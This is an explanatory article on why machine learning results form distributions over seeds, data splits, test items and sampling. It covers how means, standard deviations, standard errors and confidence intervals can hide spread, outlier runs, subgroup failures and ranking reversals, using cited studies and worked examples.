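# Reporting distributions of results in machine learning papers

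## Why is a machine learning result a distribution and not a number?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Research in the field is largely experimental. Researchers propose a new learning method, try it on a benchmark (a public collection of test questions, images or tasks) and report its score in a table next to the scores of earlier methods. Each method usually gets one number per benchmark, such as 77% of answers correct.

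Training the same program again usually gives a different score, because training involves random choices. Each score is also an average over hundreds or thousands of test questions, some of which the program answers correctly every time and some of which it never gets right. The scores from repeated training and the results on individual questions each form a distribution, which is the set of values a quantity takes together with how often it takes each one. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) treat a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable, and conclude that a proper comparison of two learning procedures has to account for how their scores are distributed.

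### One experiment, from the data to the table

Suppose a company wants to sell an instrument that sorts blood cells by type. This example comes from *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998), but the figures here are invented. Experts label 10,000 images of cells, and a research team designs a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

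Chance affects the result before any training begins. The 10,000 images are a sample, and another week at the same hospital would have supplied images of different cells. The team then randomly divides the images into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test, which are called test items. Depending on the split, most of the blurred cells may end up in the training set or in the test set. The experts also make mistakes when they label the images. Dietterich points out that if a fixed share of the test labels is wrong at random, no learning procedure can bring its error rate below that share.

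Next the team chooses hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't change, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. It tries several combinations and keeps the one that performs best on the second set of images. Many teams draw the combinations at random. Bouthillier and colleagues count even a systematic grid of settings as a source of randomness, because someone chose its limits and spacing more or less arbitrarily.

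Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. The program draws the network's starting weights at random. It then adjusts the weights after each small batch of training images, and it shuffles the images so that the batches differ from one pass to the next. Many teams add data augmentation, which randomly flips or crops images to vary the training data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Methods other than neural networks have their own sources of randomness. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, selects the features it uses at random, as *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) notes.

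Hardware is another source of variation. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Graphics processors, the chips on which most training runs, divide long sums among many cores, and some of their routines add up the parts in whatever order the cores finish. The resulting differences start out tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, and Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can store is enough to produce a noticeably different network.

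Most of the other random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and a new seed gives a new one. Researchers can also give each source of randomness its own seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes experiments that do this, changing the order of the images while keeping the starting weights and the augmented images the same. Seeds do not control rounding, which a team can make repeatable only by switching to routines that always add in the same order and are often slower. Seeds also do not carry over reliably from one computer to another. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used machine learning library, identical seeds may give different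 results on different types of processor, and the library's developers promise no exact match between releases. Even when a fixed seed does make a result repeatable, that result is only one of the many that other seeds would have given.

Finally, the trained network labels the 1,000 test images. If it gets 800 right, its accuracy is 80%. One run is one full execution of the experiment, from training to test.

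An image classifier ordinarily gives the same label whenever it receives the same image, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also introduce chance during testing. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one of them. The draw is random when a setting called the temperature is above zero. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at zero the model should in theory always take the most probable token. In practice, the answers of an online service can vary even then. Thinking Machines traces most of this variation to the load on the server, which changes how many users' requests are processed together in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which of two almost equally probable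 tokens is chosen. The two answers can diverge from that token on. For a language model, then, a run may also mean testing a trained model once on a benchmark, without retraining it.

### The method and the trained model

The team's method is the learning procedure it designed, and a trained model is the network that came out of one run. Dietterich makes the same distinction between a learning algorithm, which constructs a classifier from labelled examples, and the classifier, which assigns an input to a class. The blood-cell company needs one good trained model, because it will copy the same weights into every instrument it sells. It does not matter how the rejected attempts turned out. Dietterich's second case is an e-mail program that learns to recognise each user's junk mail. The software trains repeatedly on data that the seller never sees, so the seller has to choose a method that reliably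 produces good models.

In a simplified version of the notation that Bouthillier and colleagues use, the score of a run is a function

s(m, d, ξ),

where m is the method, d is the division of the data and ξ stands for all the random choices during tuning and training. A trained model comes from one particular d and one particular ξ. A claim about the method concerns the scores that appear when m stays fixed and d and ξ vary.

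Research papers mostly make claims about methods, and one run of each method cannot support those claims. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) explain why in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. Suppose method X can produce the models X1, X2 and X3, depending on the seed, and method Y can produce Y1, Y2 and Y3. If researchers train only X2 and Y3 and find that X2 is better, they cannot conclude that X is the better method, because Y1 and Y2 might both have beaten X2.

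Reimers and Gurevych also consider the case where X and Y are the same method, run twice with different seeds. One of the two models will usually score higher. The gap may well pass a significance test, which estimates how easily a lucky choice of test items could produce it, and the higher-scoring model may indeed do better on new items too. But the methods are identical, so the test supports a conclusion only about the two models. To compare methods, the researcher has to train with each one several times and compare the two sets of scores.

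People who buy access to a finished model cannot retrain it and have no need to. Bouthillier and colleagues write that the choice of test data is then the only source of variation left. This is true if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model's results also vary because its answers are drawn at random.

### Spread across runs, test items and data sets

The spread of scores across runs shows prospective users what results to expect if they train the model themselves. To measure it, researchers repeat the experiment with new seeds and, if resources allow, with new data splits and a fresh hyperparameter search. For a language model that is already trained, they repeat the benchmark to measure how much the score changes when the model answers every question again.

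Results also vary across test items, and this variation shows which cases the system fails on. Two systems can have the same average but very different patterns of failure. Suppose two language models answer the same 100 questions. The first always gets the same 50 right and the other 50 wrong, while the second has an even chance of getting each question right. Both average 50%. If the test is repeated, the first model scores 50 again with the same failures, so its users can learn which questions to avoid. The second will probably score between 40 and 60, with different failures each time.

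Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, expresses this difference as an equation. Let A be a model's score on one question x, given the random choices ε, and let the variance, Var, be the average squared distance from the mean. Then

Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A]),

where E stands for an average. The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and Wang names it data noise. The second measures how much the model's answers to one and the same question vary, which is prediction noise. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both models in the example have a total variance of 0.25. For the first model all of it is data noise, for the second all of it is prediction noise.

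Data noise matters when a reader wants to know how the model would do on other questions of the same sort. It doesn't matter for a test like the written driving test, which Wang mentions, because the questions are public and a candidate needs to master only those. Most benchmarks, however, are meant to measure some wider ability. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. The percentage may be the same for both, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy.

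Results also vary across data sets and prompts, so a result in one setting may not carry over to another. A method that does well on blood cells may do badly on X-rays, and more runs on blood cells would not reveal this. Dietterich calls comparing methods across new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. A language model may also answer one phrasing of a question correctly and another incorrectly, so *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends testing each question in several phrasings with the same meaning and reporting strict, average and lenient accuracy over them.

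### Five scores and their summaries

Suppose the blood-cell team gets accuracies of 62, 79, 80, 81 and 83% from five runs. A number computed from a sample like this is called a statistic, and a few statistics appear often in papers.

- The mean, or average, is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are: 385 / 5 = 77.
- The median is the middle score when they stand in order, here 80.
- The maximum is the highest score, 83.
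- A quantile is the value below which a given share of the scores fall; the median is the 50% quantile, and the 25% quantile of these five scores is 79 by the most common convention.
- A histogram is a chart that divides the range of scores into equal bins and draws a bar for the number of scores in each: with bins five points wide, starting at 60, the bars have heights of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 3.

The mean and the median differ because one run went badly. OpenStax's *Measures of the Center of the Data*, a textbook chapter, recommends the median when there are extreme values, because their exact size does not affect the median. If the worst run had scored 12 instead of 62, the mean would have dropped to 67 and the median would have stayed at 80. A histogram shows the stray run itself. According to NIST's *Histogram*, a page in the institute's statistics handbook, a histogram also shows the centre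 of the data, how widely they spread, whether they lean to one side and whether they form more than one peak.

### What each average removes

Some information is lost before anyone computes an average. When the team marks an image as wrongly classified, it doesn't record which type the network chose, although some errors matter far more to a doctor than others.

Averaging over test items then discards the information about which images the network got wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test images show a rare type of cell, and the network mislabels all of them and labels the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 95%. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes a similar case, in which overall accuracy is respectable but accuracy for one group of people is zero. Averaging also discards the information about whether different runs make the same errors. Two runs with 80% accuracy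 make 200 errors each, and they may share all of these errors or none.

The five runs have a mean score of 77, which none of them achieved. Four scored higher, and one scored much lower, at 62. A hospital that plans to train the network once has good reason to ask about the 62, but would not find it in the table.

Some papers also average over data sets. A method that scores 95 on one and 55 on another looks the same as a method that scores 75 on both, though a user whose data resembles the second set should prefer the method that scores 75. An experiment with five runs on each of four data sets, and 1,000 test items per data set, produces 20,000 right-or-wrong results. The average reduces these to one number, from which readers cannot recover the individual results.

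## What does a single summary number hide?

Suppose a researcher trains two methods, A and B, ten times each on the same task, with a new seed every time. The table lists the accuracies in per cent, from lowest to highest.

| Method | Ten runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72, 74, 75, 78, 80, 80, 82, 85, 86, 88 | 80 |
| B | 65, 80, 81, 81, 81, 82, 82, 82, 83, 83 | 80 |

A paper that reported only the means would show a tie. But B's scores are close together except for one failed run, while A's are widely spread with no outlier.

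A user who plans to train only once would probably do better with B. If the ten runs are typical, B has a 90% chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with 60% for A. B also has a 10% chance of producing a very bad model, but the user would easily notice a score of 65 on the validation data, and training again would probably fix it. A user who can train ten times and keep the best model has reason to prefer A, which reached 88, while B never got past 83. Without the failed run, B would average almost 82, so it is worth the researcher's time to find out what went wrong.

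If the researcher had run each method only once, the winner would have depended on luck. There are 100 ways to pair one run of A with one run of B. B is ahead in 54 of them, A is ahead in 41, and 5 are ties.

### The same method against itself

Much of the early evidence on real methods comes from sequence tagging, in which a program labels every word of a sentence, for example as part of the name of a person or a place. The usual measure is the F1 score. Let P, the precision, be the share of the program's labels that are correct, and let R, the recall, be the share of the real names that it finds. Then

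F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

*Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) evaluated 50,000 networks on five tasks and proposed that papers compare distributions of scores instead of single scores. For two recent systems that find names in text, changing only the random seed moved the F1 score by about one percentage point, enough to make the same system look either state of the art or mediocre.

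A year later Reimers and Gurevych gave the exact ranges as 89.88 to 91.00 for one system and 90.19 to 90.81 for the other. The original papers had reported 90.94 and 91.21, according to Coakley and Gundersen's *Measuring deep learning performance* (2026). That gap of 0.27 points is smaller than either system's range. Over many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better, judging by the quartiles of its scores (the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles).

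In the main experiment of their 2018 paper, Reimers and Gurevych compared a method with an exact copy of itself. For each of seven tagging tasks, they trained 100,000 models that differed only in their seeds and assigned half to each copy. They then paired models from the two copies and tested each pair for a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. Because the methods were identical, about 5% of pairs should have differed significantly, but 11% to 34% did, depending on the task. The problem was worst in detecting mentions of events in text, where 5% of pairs differed by more than 4.3 points and the largest gap was 9 points.

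Researchers often train a model many times and submit only the run that did best on development data, a separate set of examples used for tuning. Reimers and Gurevych repeated the comparison using the best of 50 runs from each side, and the test still showed a difference in 9 to 29% of pairs. Picking the best run helped so little because development scores predicted test scores poorly. Across the seven tasks, the rank correlation between the two scores was between −0.02 and 0.42, where 1 means the two scores rank the runs identically and about 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

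### Which source of chance matters most

Rerunning an experiment with a new random seed usually leaves the data unchanged. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation in five case studies: image classification, image segmentation (labelling every pixel), two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule. They changed each source 200 times while keeping the others fixed.

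Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data caused the most variance. To imitate new data, they used bootstrapping. They drew a training set at random from the available examples, with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all, and they tested on the examples left over. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, as did changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search added about as much variance, on average, as changing the starting weights.

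Much of the effect of the data comes from the limited size of test sets. If a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly, and the test has n independent items, then the standard deviation of its accuracy (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

One of the language tasks has 277 test items and an accuracy of about 66%, so the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The image classification task has 10,000 test items and an accuracy of about 91%, so the formula gives 0.3 points. These estimates were close to the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues measured.

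They also found that, on two of the tasks, the total variation was about as large as the individual improvements in the best published score. A paper that tries five seeds on one fixed division of the data leaves out the largest source of variation.

### A hundred runs at a time

Coakley and Gundersen say that studies that repeat an experiment typically do so three to ten times, which is too few to show the shape of a distribution. They ran each of 186 experiments with 100 seeds, for a total of 18,600 runs, and kept the data, settings, software and hardware fixed. The task was to classify images in 28 of the experiments and to forecast a time series, such as road traffic, the weather or the temperature of an electricity transformer, in the other 158.

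The spread depended on the method and on how long it trained. After ten passes through the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the image classifier ResNet20 averaged 76% accuracy, and its best and worst runs were 11 points apart. After 200 passes, it averaged 91%, and its best and worst runs were 1.2 points apart.

Longer training made some forecasting methods less consistent. On one series of electrical transformer temperatures, Autoformer's average error rose from 0.46 after one pass through the training data to 0.51 after ten. The gap between its best and worst runs rose from 0.09 to 0.27, more than half the average error. The usual rule of ending training when results stop improving would probably have stopped Autoformer after the first pass. NLinear, a much simpler method, had an average error of 0.39 after ten passes and a gap of less than 0.001.

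Coakley and Gundersen also compared 122 distributions with the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that many statistical formulas assume. A test rejected normality for 71 of them. The departure was substantial in 39 cases, 37 of them from forecasting. Most of the distributions for image classifiers were close to normal.

Forecasting also produced more runs like B's 65. To count such runs, Coakley and Gundersen measured the width of the middle half of the scores. A run was an outlier if its score lay more than one and a half times that width beyond either end of the middle half. By this rule, forecasting experiments averaged 2.8 unusually bad runs in 100, and image classifiers trained from scratch averaged 1.0. If 3 runs in 100 go badly wrong, a paper that reports five runs will include none of them 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

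Unusually bad runs are hard to predict from the mean. Among the image classifiers, Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable relation between the average score and the gap between the best and worst runs. In forecasting, more accurate methods tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was only about 0.4. NLinear did well on both average error and overall spread but had the highest frequency of unusually bad runs.

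In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) found much larger spreads in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. They trained nine methods with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial news, detecting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions. The four older statistical methods gave almost the same result every time. The other five were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their F1 scores exceeded 0.07 in nine of the eleven combinations of method and task. XLNet, one of the transformers, averaged 0.67 on the sentiment task with a standard deviation of 0.21. Some methods' scores were also closer to a normal distribution than others.

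Yuan and Zobel conclude that many of these scores are effectively unknown. They contrast these scores with published claims that RoBERTa, another transformer, beats XLNet by 0.0132 or 0.008, none of which included a test of other seeds. The choice of test items does not explain the variation, because resampling the sentiment test set changed the F1 scores only about a tenth as much.

These figures may still overstate the spread that a careful user would see, because Yuan and Zobel used the same training settings for all the transformers instead of tuning each one. At least one model, RoBERTa, seems to have learned nothing from the fake news data. Its recall, averaged over the two classes, was 0.50 every time they resampled the test set. A model gets that score when it gives every statement the same label, because it gets all of one class right and none of the other.

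Yuan and Zobel reply that tuning would be a defence only if it were reasonable to choose a seed after seeing the results. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a better learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) might prevent failed runs whatever the seed. A transformer can also be stable without individual tuning, as T5 was, with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

### Problems that always pass or always fail

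In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that automatically checks whether programs are correct. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3, for a total of 15,840 attempts.

With the more detailed prompt, an average of 79.7% of the problems either passed all five attempts or failed all five. A histogram of passes per problem would therefore have tall bars at 0 and 5 and little between them.

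Models with similar averages can still differ in reliability. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 54.1% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 53.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.4% of the problems on all five attempts, compared with 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who needs a correct program every time would rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 higher, although the difference is only seven problems and might not hold on other problems.

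Zhou and colleagues use the two components of Wang's equation to work out how much repetition can help. With N problems and R runs, the variance of the average score is

Var = (σ² + μ / R) / N,

where σ² is the data noise, from differences between problems, and μ is the prediction noise, from differences between attempts at the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term. For GPT-4.1, σ² is 0.188 and μ is 0.055, so even endless repetition would make the uncertainty only about 12% narrower than a single run does. The figure is 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Reducing the rest would take more problems.

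After accounting for both components, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish with 95% confidence between the entries in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard. These results come from one benchmark at one temperature. Repetition would help more at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

### Errors that fall on one group

A stable average can hide unstable results on parts of the data. Coakley and Gundersen cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

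An average can also hide a systematic failure. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, give the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

The example comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial systems. Buolamwini and Gebru first found that two existing collections of face images consisted mostly of people with lighter skin, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other. They then built a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. All three systems did worst on women with darker skin, with error rates of up to 34.7%.

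Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new collection. In the 90% example, their error rate of 34.5% accounts for 0.213 × 34.5 ≈ 7.3 of the 10 percentage points of error. Nearly three quarters of the mistakes therefore involved about a fifth of the people.

The 90% also depends on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people are women with darker skin and 59.4% are men with lighter skin. If the error rate in each group stayed the same, the program would score about 96% on IJB-A.

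Burnell and colleagues also describe a breast cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result would not learn that the system and the radiologists could catch each other's mistakes.

### Leads that reverse

When a benchmark combines several tasks, the average also depends on how much weight each task gets. Burnell and colleagues point out that BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, weights a task about sports the same as one about causal reasoning. A method can have the highest average and still be the wrong choice for a user who cares mostly about a few of the tasks.

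Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, measured how often this happens in root cause analysis. Many large online applications are made up of small programs, called services, that depend on one another. When something breaks, a root cause analysis method uses measurements such as processor load and response times to rank the services that may have caused the fault. Hu and colleagues ran 16 methods on three families of benchmarks, which together contain 778 cases from 11 subsystems (separate applications or traffic conditions).

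For every pair of methods, they calculated the difference in accuracy on each subsystem. The margin is the size of the average difference, and the spread is the standard deviation of the differences. Two pairs from the same benchmark illustrate the calculation, in percentage points.

| Application | BARO minus CIRCA | RCD minus CausalRCA |
|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | +6.4 | −7.5 |
| Sock Shop | +14.4 | +21.3 |
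| Train Ticket | +23.2 | −4.8 |
| Margin | 14.7 | 3.0 |
| Spread | 8.4 | 15.9 |

BARO does better than CIRCA on all three applications. RCD leads CausalRCA overall only because of its results on Sock Shop, and CausalRCA does better on the other two.

Hu and colleagues examined 23 pairs of published methods in this way. The margin was larger than the spread in 15 pairs, and 14 of those leads held on every subsystem. The margin was smaller in the other 8 pairs, and 6 of those leads reversed on at least one subsystem.

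The contrast is partly arithmetic. No number in a set of three can lie more than about 1.15 standard deviations from the set's mean, and in a set of four the limit is 1.5. Each benchmark family has three or four subsystems, so a mean margin above that limit cannot reverse on any of them. It could still reverse on a new system.

Hu and colleagues tested this by leaving out one subsystem at a time and ranking the methods on the rest. They compared each pair of adjacent methods in the ranking on the subsystem they had left out. In 8 of 36 comparisons, the higher-ranked method did worse. The margin and spread on the remaining subsystems did not predict these reversals. The order reversed in 4 of the 19 comparisons where the lead was larger than the spread, and in 4 of the 17 where it was not.

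Some of the reversals may also be noise, since two of the subsystems have only eight cases each. Of the seven pairs that reversed, only two had a 95% confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero. Across repeated experiments, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

### When one number is enough

Burnell and colleagues accept that averages show performance at a glance and make systems easy to compare. The spread arguably matters little when the difference between two methods is large, or when a reader only wants to know which is better.

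This is often true for large differences. In Coakley and Gundersen's experiments on CIFAR-10, ResNet20 averaged 91.2% after full training, while ViT-S-8, a transformer for images, averaged 78.2%. Each model's best and worst runs were at most 1.4 points apart, so any single run of each would have ranked the two correctly. Some rankings also hold across systems. In the root cause analysis audit, ε-Diagnosis never beat another published method on any subsystem in the main comparison, so an operator could safely have ruled it out from its average.

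A reader needs to know the spread of results to judge whether a difference is large. On one of Reimers and Gurevych's tasks, dividing sentences into phrases, the largest difference between two runs of the same method was 0.56 points, so a one-point lead would be impressive. On event detection, where one pair of runs in twenty differed by more than 4 points by chance, the same lead would mean very little. A paper doesn't have to measure the spread itself if someone has already published it for the same task and a similar method.

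Even a large lead may depend on the test data. On Sock Shop, BARO beat CausalRCA by 67 percentage points. When Hu and colleagues used a second release of the benchmark, with new faults in the same applications, BARO was 8 points behind. The accuracy of its first answer had fallen from 84.8% to 6.7%. The new release included measurements of disk activity, and BARO ranked one of these first in 81 of the 90 cases. The true cause was still among its first three answers 96% of the time, which first-answer accuracy did not show. Repeating the runs on the first release would not have exposed BARO's problem with disk measurements.

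Even a reader who wants only a ranking must choose what to rank by. A and B tie on the mean, A has the better best run, and B reaches 80 more often. *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves* (Turan, Loog and Tax, 2026) compared rankings of classical classifiers on ten data sets, with 1,000 repetitions for each training set size. One ranking used the mean and two standard deviations, and the other used the 97.5% quantile. These two measures would nearly coincide for a normal distribution, but the top three methods differed with 94% probability, according to Coakley and Gundersen's summary.

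Summary scores are more reliable for broad rankings than for fine ones. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the best model passed 87% of its attempts and the weakest 31%, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. However, the 95% interval for leaderboard rank covered two to four positions for all but one model.

In root cause analysis, the average was a useful but imperfect guide to choosing a method. For each of the 11 subsystems, Hu and colleagues chose the published method with the highest average on the others. This was the best choice on 8 subsystems and fell at most 12.5 percentage points short of the best on the other 3. The average was a worse guide in the second release. CIRCA had the highest average of the published methods, at 66%, but on Train Ticket it scored 54% and a method named SimpleRCA scored 80%, so an operator of a similar system who relied on the average would have chosen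 the wrong method.

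## What does a standard deviation tell the reader, and when does it mislead?

Papers that report more than a mean usually add one number after a plus-minus sign, as in 80 ± 5.35. That number may be the standard deviation of the scores, the standard error of their mean, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

### Three numbers from ten runs

For n scores x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄, the sample standard deviation is

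s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)).

Method A's ten scores differ from their mean of 80 by −8, −6, −5, −2, 0, 0, 2, 5, 6 and 8. The squares of these differences add up to 258, so the standard deviation is s = √(258 / 9) = 5.35. The formula divides by n − 1 because the mean comes from the same scores. As *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains, the mean and any nine scores determine the tenth, so only nine of the ten differences are free to vary.

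The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between individual runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Adding runs makes the estimate of the standard deviation more reliable but doesn't tend to make it smaller.

The standard error describes the mean:

SE = s / √n.

The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For A, it is 5.35 / √10 = 1.69. It estimates how far the mean of ten runs typically lies from the mean of an unlimited number of runs. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error.

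A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

x̄ ± t × SE,

where the multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the number of runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives t = 2.262 for ten runs, compared with 1.96 for a very large number. The larger value allows for the uncertainty in s. A's half-width is therefore 2.262 × 1.69 = 3.83, and the interval runs from 76.2 to 83.8.

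Method B's scores differ from 80 by −15, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The squares of these differences also add up to 258, so B has the same three values as A.

| Number after "±" | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 80 ± 5.35 | 80 ± 5.35 |
| Standard error | 80 ± 1.69 | 80 ± 1.69 |
| 95% interval half-width | 80 ± 3.83 | 80 ± 3.83 |

B's failed run contributes 225 of B's total squared deviation of 258, and the other nine runs have a standard deviation of only 1.0, but a reader of any of these rows would still see a tie.

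### Which quantity, and which source of chance

A reader who sees "80 ± 1.69" without a label may take 1.69 for a standard deviation when it is a standard error, and conclude that the runs hardly differ. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) describes this mistake among readers of pharmacology journals. The range of one standard error either side of the mean is also hard to interpret, because it is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three measurements. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) reports that in biomedicine, clinical papers mostly give the standard deviation and basic science papers the standard error. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) shows that the checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors to state which of the two they use and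 which source of variation it covers.

The source of variation can matter more than the choice of formula. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith et al., 2024) examines few-shot learning, in which a program learns new categories from a handful of labelled examples. Researchers usually test these programs on hundreds of small tasks, all drawn from one collection of images, and report the mean accuracy with a 95% interval.

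One of the collections, DTD, has 840 test images of textures. The usual set-up draws 600 tasks of 100 images each, so an average image appears about 71 times. The interval then shows how much the mean would change if researchers drew new tasks from the same images, but not how much it would change with new images. One method scored 79.59 ± 0.52 in this set-up. When Lafargue and colleagues used each image only once, they could make at most eight tasks, and the same method scored 84.00 ± 4.50.

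Both intervals are legitimate, but they measure different things. Lafargue and colleagues compared four combinations of image model and learning method on DTD. None of the narrow intervals overlapped, so every difference looked conclusive, but the wide intervals all overlapped. Researchers can also make the narrow interval as small as they like by drawing more tasks, without collecting new images.

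### A standard deviation from few runs

The standard deviation s computed from a few runs is a poor estimate of σ, the standard deviation that an unlimited number of runs would give. If the scores are normally distributed, then (n − 1)s² / σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of runs. This gives a 95% interval for σ, shown here as a multiple of s.

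| Runs | 95% interval for σ | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s to 6.28 s | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s to 2.87 s | 1.24 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s to 1.83 s | 0.72 s |
| 30 | 0.80 s to 1.34 s | 0.37 s |

A standard deviation of 2 points from five runs is compatible with a true value from 1.2 to 5.7. This makes it hard to show that one method is more stable than another. With five runs of each, the larger standard deviation has to be more than three times the smaller for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

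The table is too optimistic for methods that occasionally fail. If one in ten of B's runs fails in the long run, a researcher who trains it ten times has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no failures. The scores would then look like B's nine good runs, with a mean of about 81.7 and a standard deviation of about 1, and the 95% interval would run from about 81.0 to 82.4, which excludes the true mean of 80.

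### Lopsided and two-peaked results

A symmetric bar suggests that scores are as likely to fall above the mean as below it. B's bar, which covers one standard deviation either side of the mean, runs from 74.6 to 85.4. No run scored above 83, and the only run below 80 scored 65, far below the bar. Motulsky notes that such bars are symmetrical by definition, so they cannot show asymmetry in the data.

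When scores are close to a limit, the error bar may include impossible values. Four runs at 99% and one at 84% have a mean of 96% and a standard deviation of 6.7, so the bar extends to 102.7%. Lafargue and colleagues published an accuracy of 99.39 ± 0.84 on a collection of flower images, which also passes 100%.

A standard deviation also misleads, in a different way, when scores have two peaks. If five runs score 50 and five score 90, the paper would report 70 ± 21, although every run was 20 points away from 70. A user would want to know that training either works or fails, and about how often. Krishnamachari recommends reporting the median and the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles when results are lopsided or contain outliers. Those figures would show that B's results are lopsided, but the median of the two-peaked scores is also 70.

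### Test items mistaken for runs

To calculate a standard error, a researcher has to decide what counts as one result. Krishnamachari gives the example of a network simulation that measures the delays of a million data packets in one run. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of a million gives a tiny standard error, but the packets share one set of random conditions, so the experiment has been done only once.

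Similar mistakes are easy to make with language model benchmarks, because test items and runs both add uncertainty. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model gives the same answers on every run, the standard deviation across runs is zero, and a paper could report 50 ± 0 and 52 ± 0. But another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because the score of a model with 50% accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 across such sets of questions. Wang therefore asks researchers to specify which kind of noise they measured.

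Pooling all the results is also wrong. The programming study by Zhou and colleagues has five attempts at each of 99 problems, or 495 results per model and prompt. Treating these as independent gives one interval that fits neither of the questions a reader might ask. For example, if a model's data noise were 0.188 and its prediction noise 0.055, the half-widths in percentage points would be as follows.

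| Calculation | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems of the same kind | 8.8 |
| Accuracy on these 99 problems | 2.1 |
| All 495 results pooled | 4.3 |

Zhou and colleagues found that, across the models, the pooled interval was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set.

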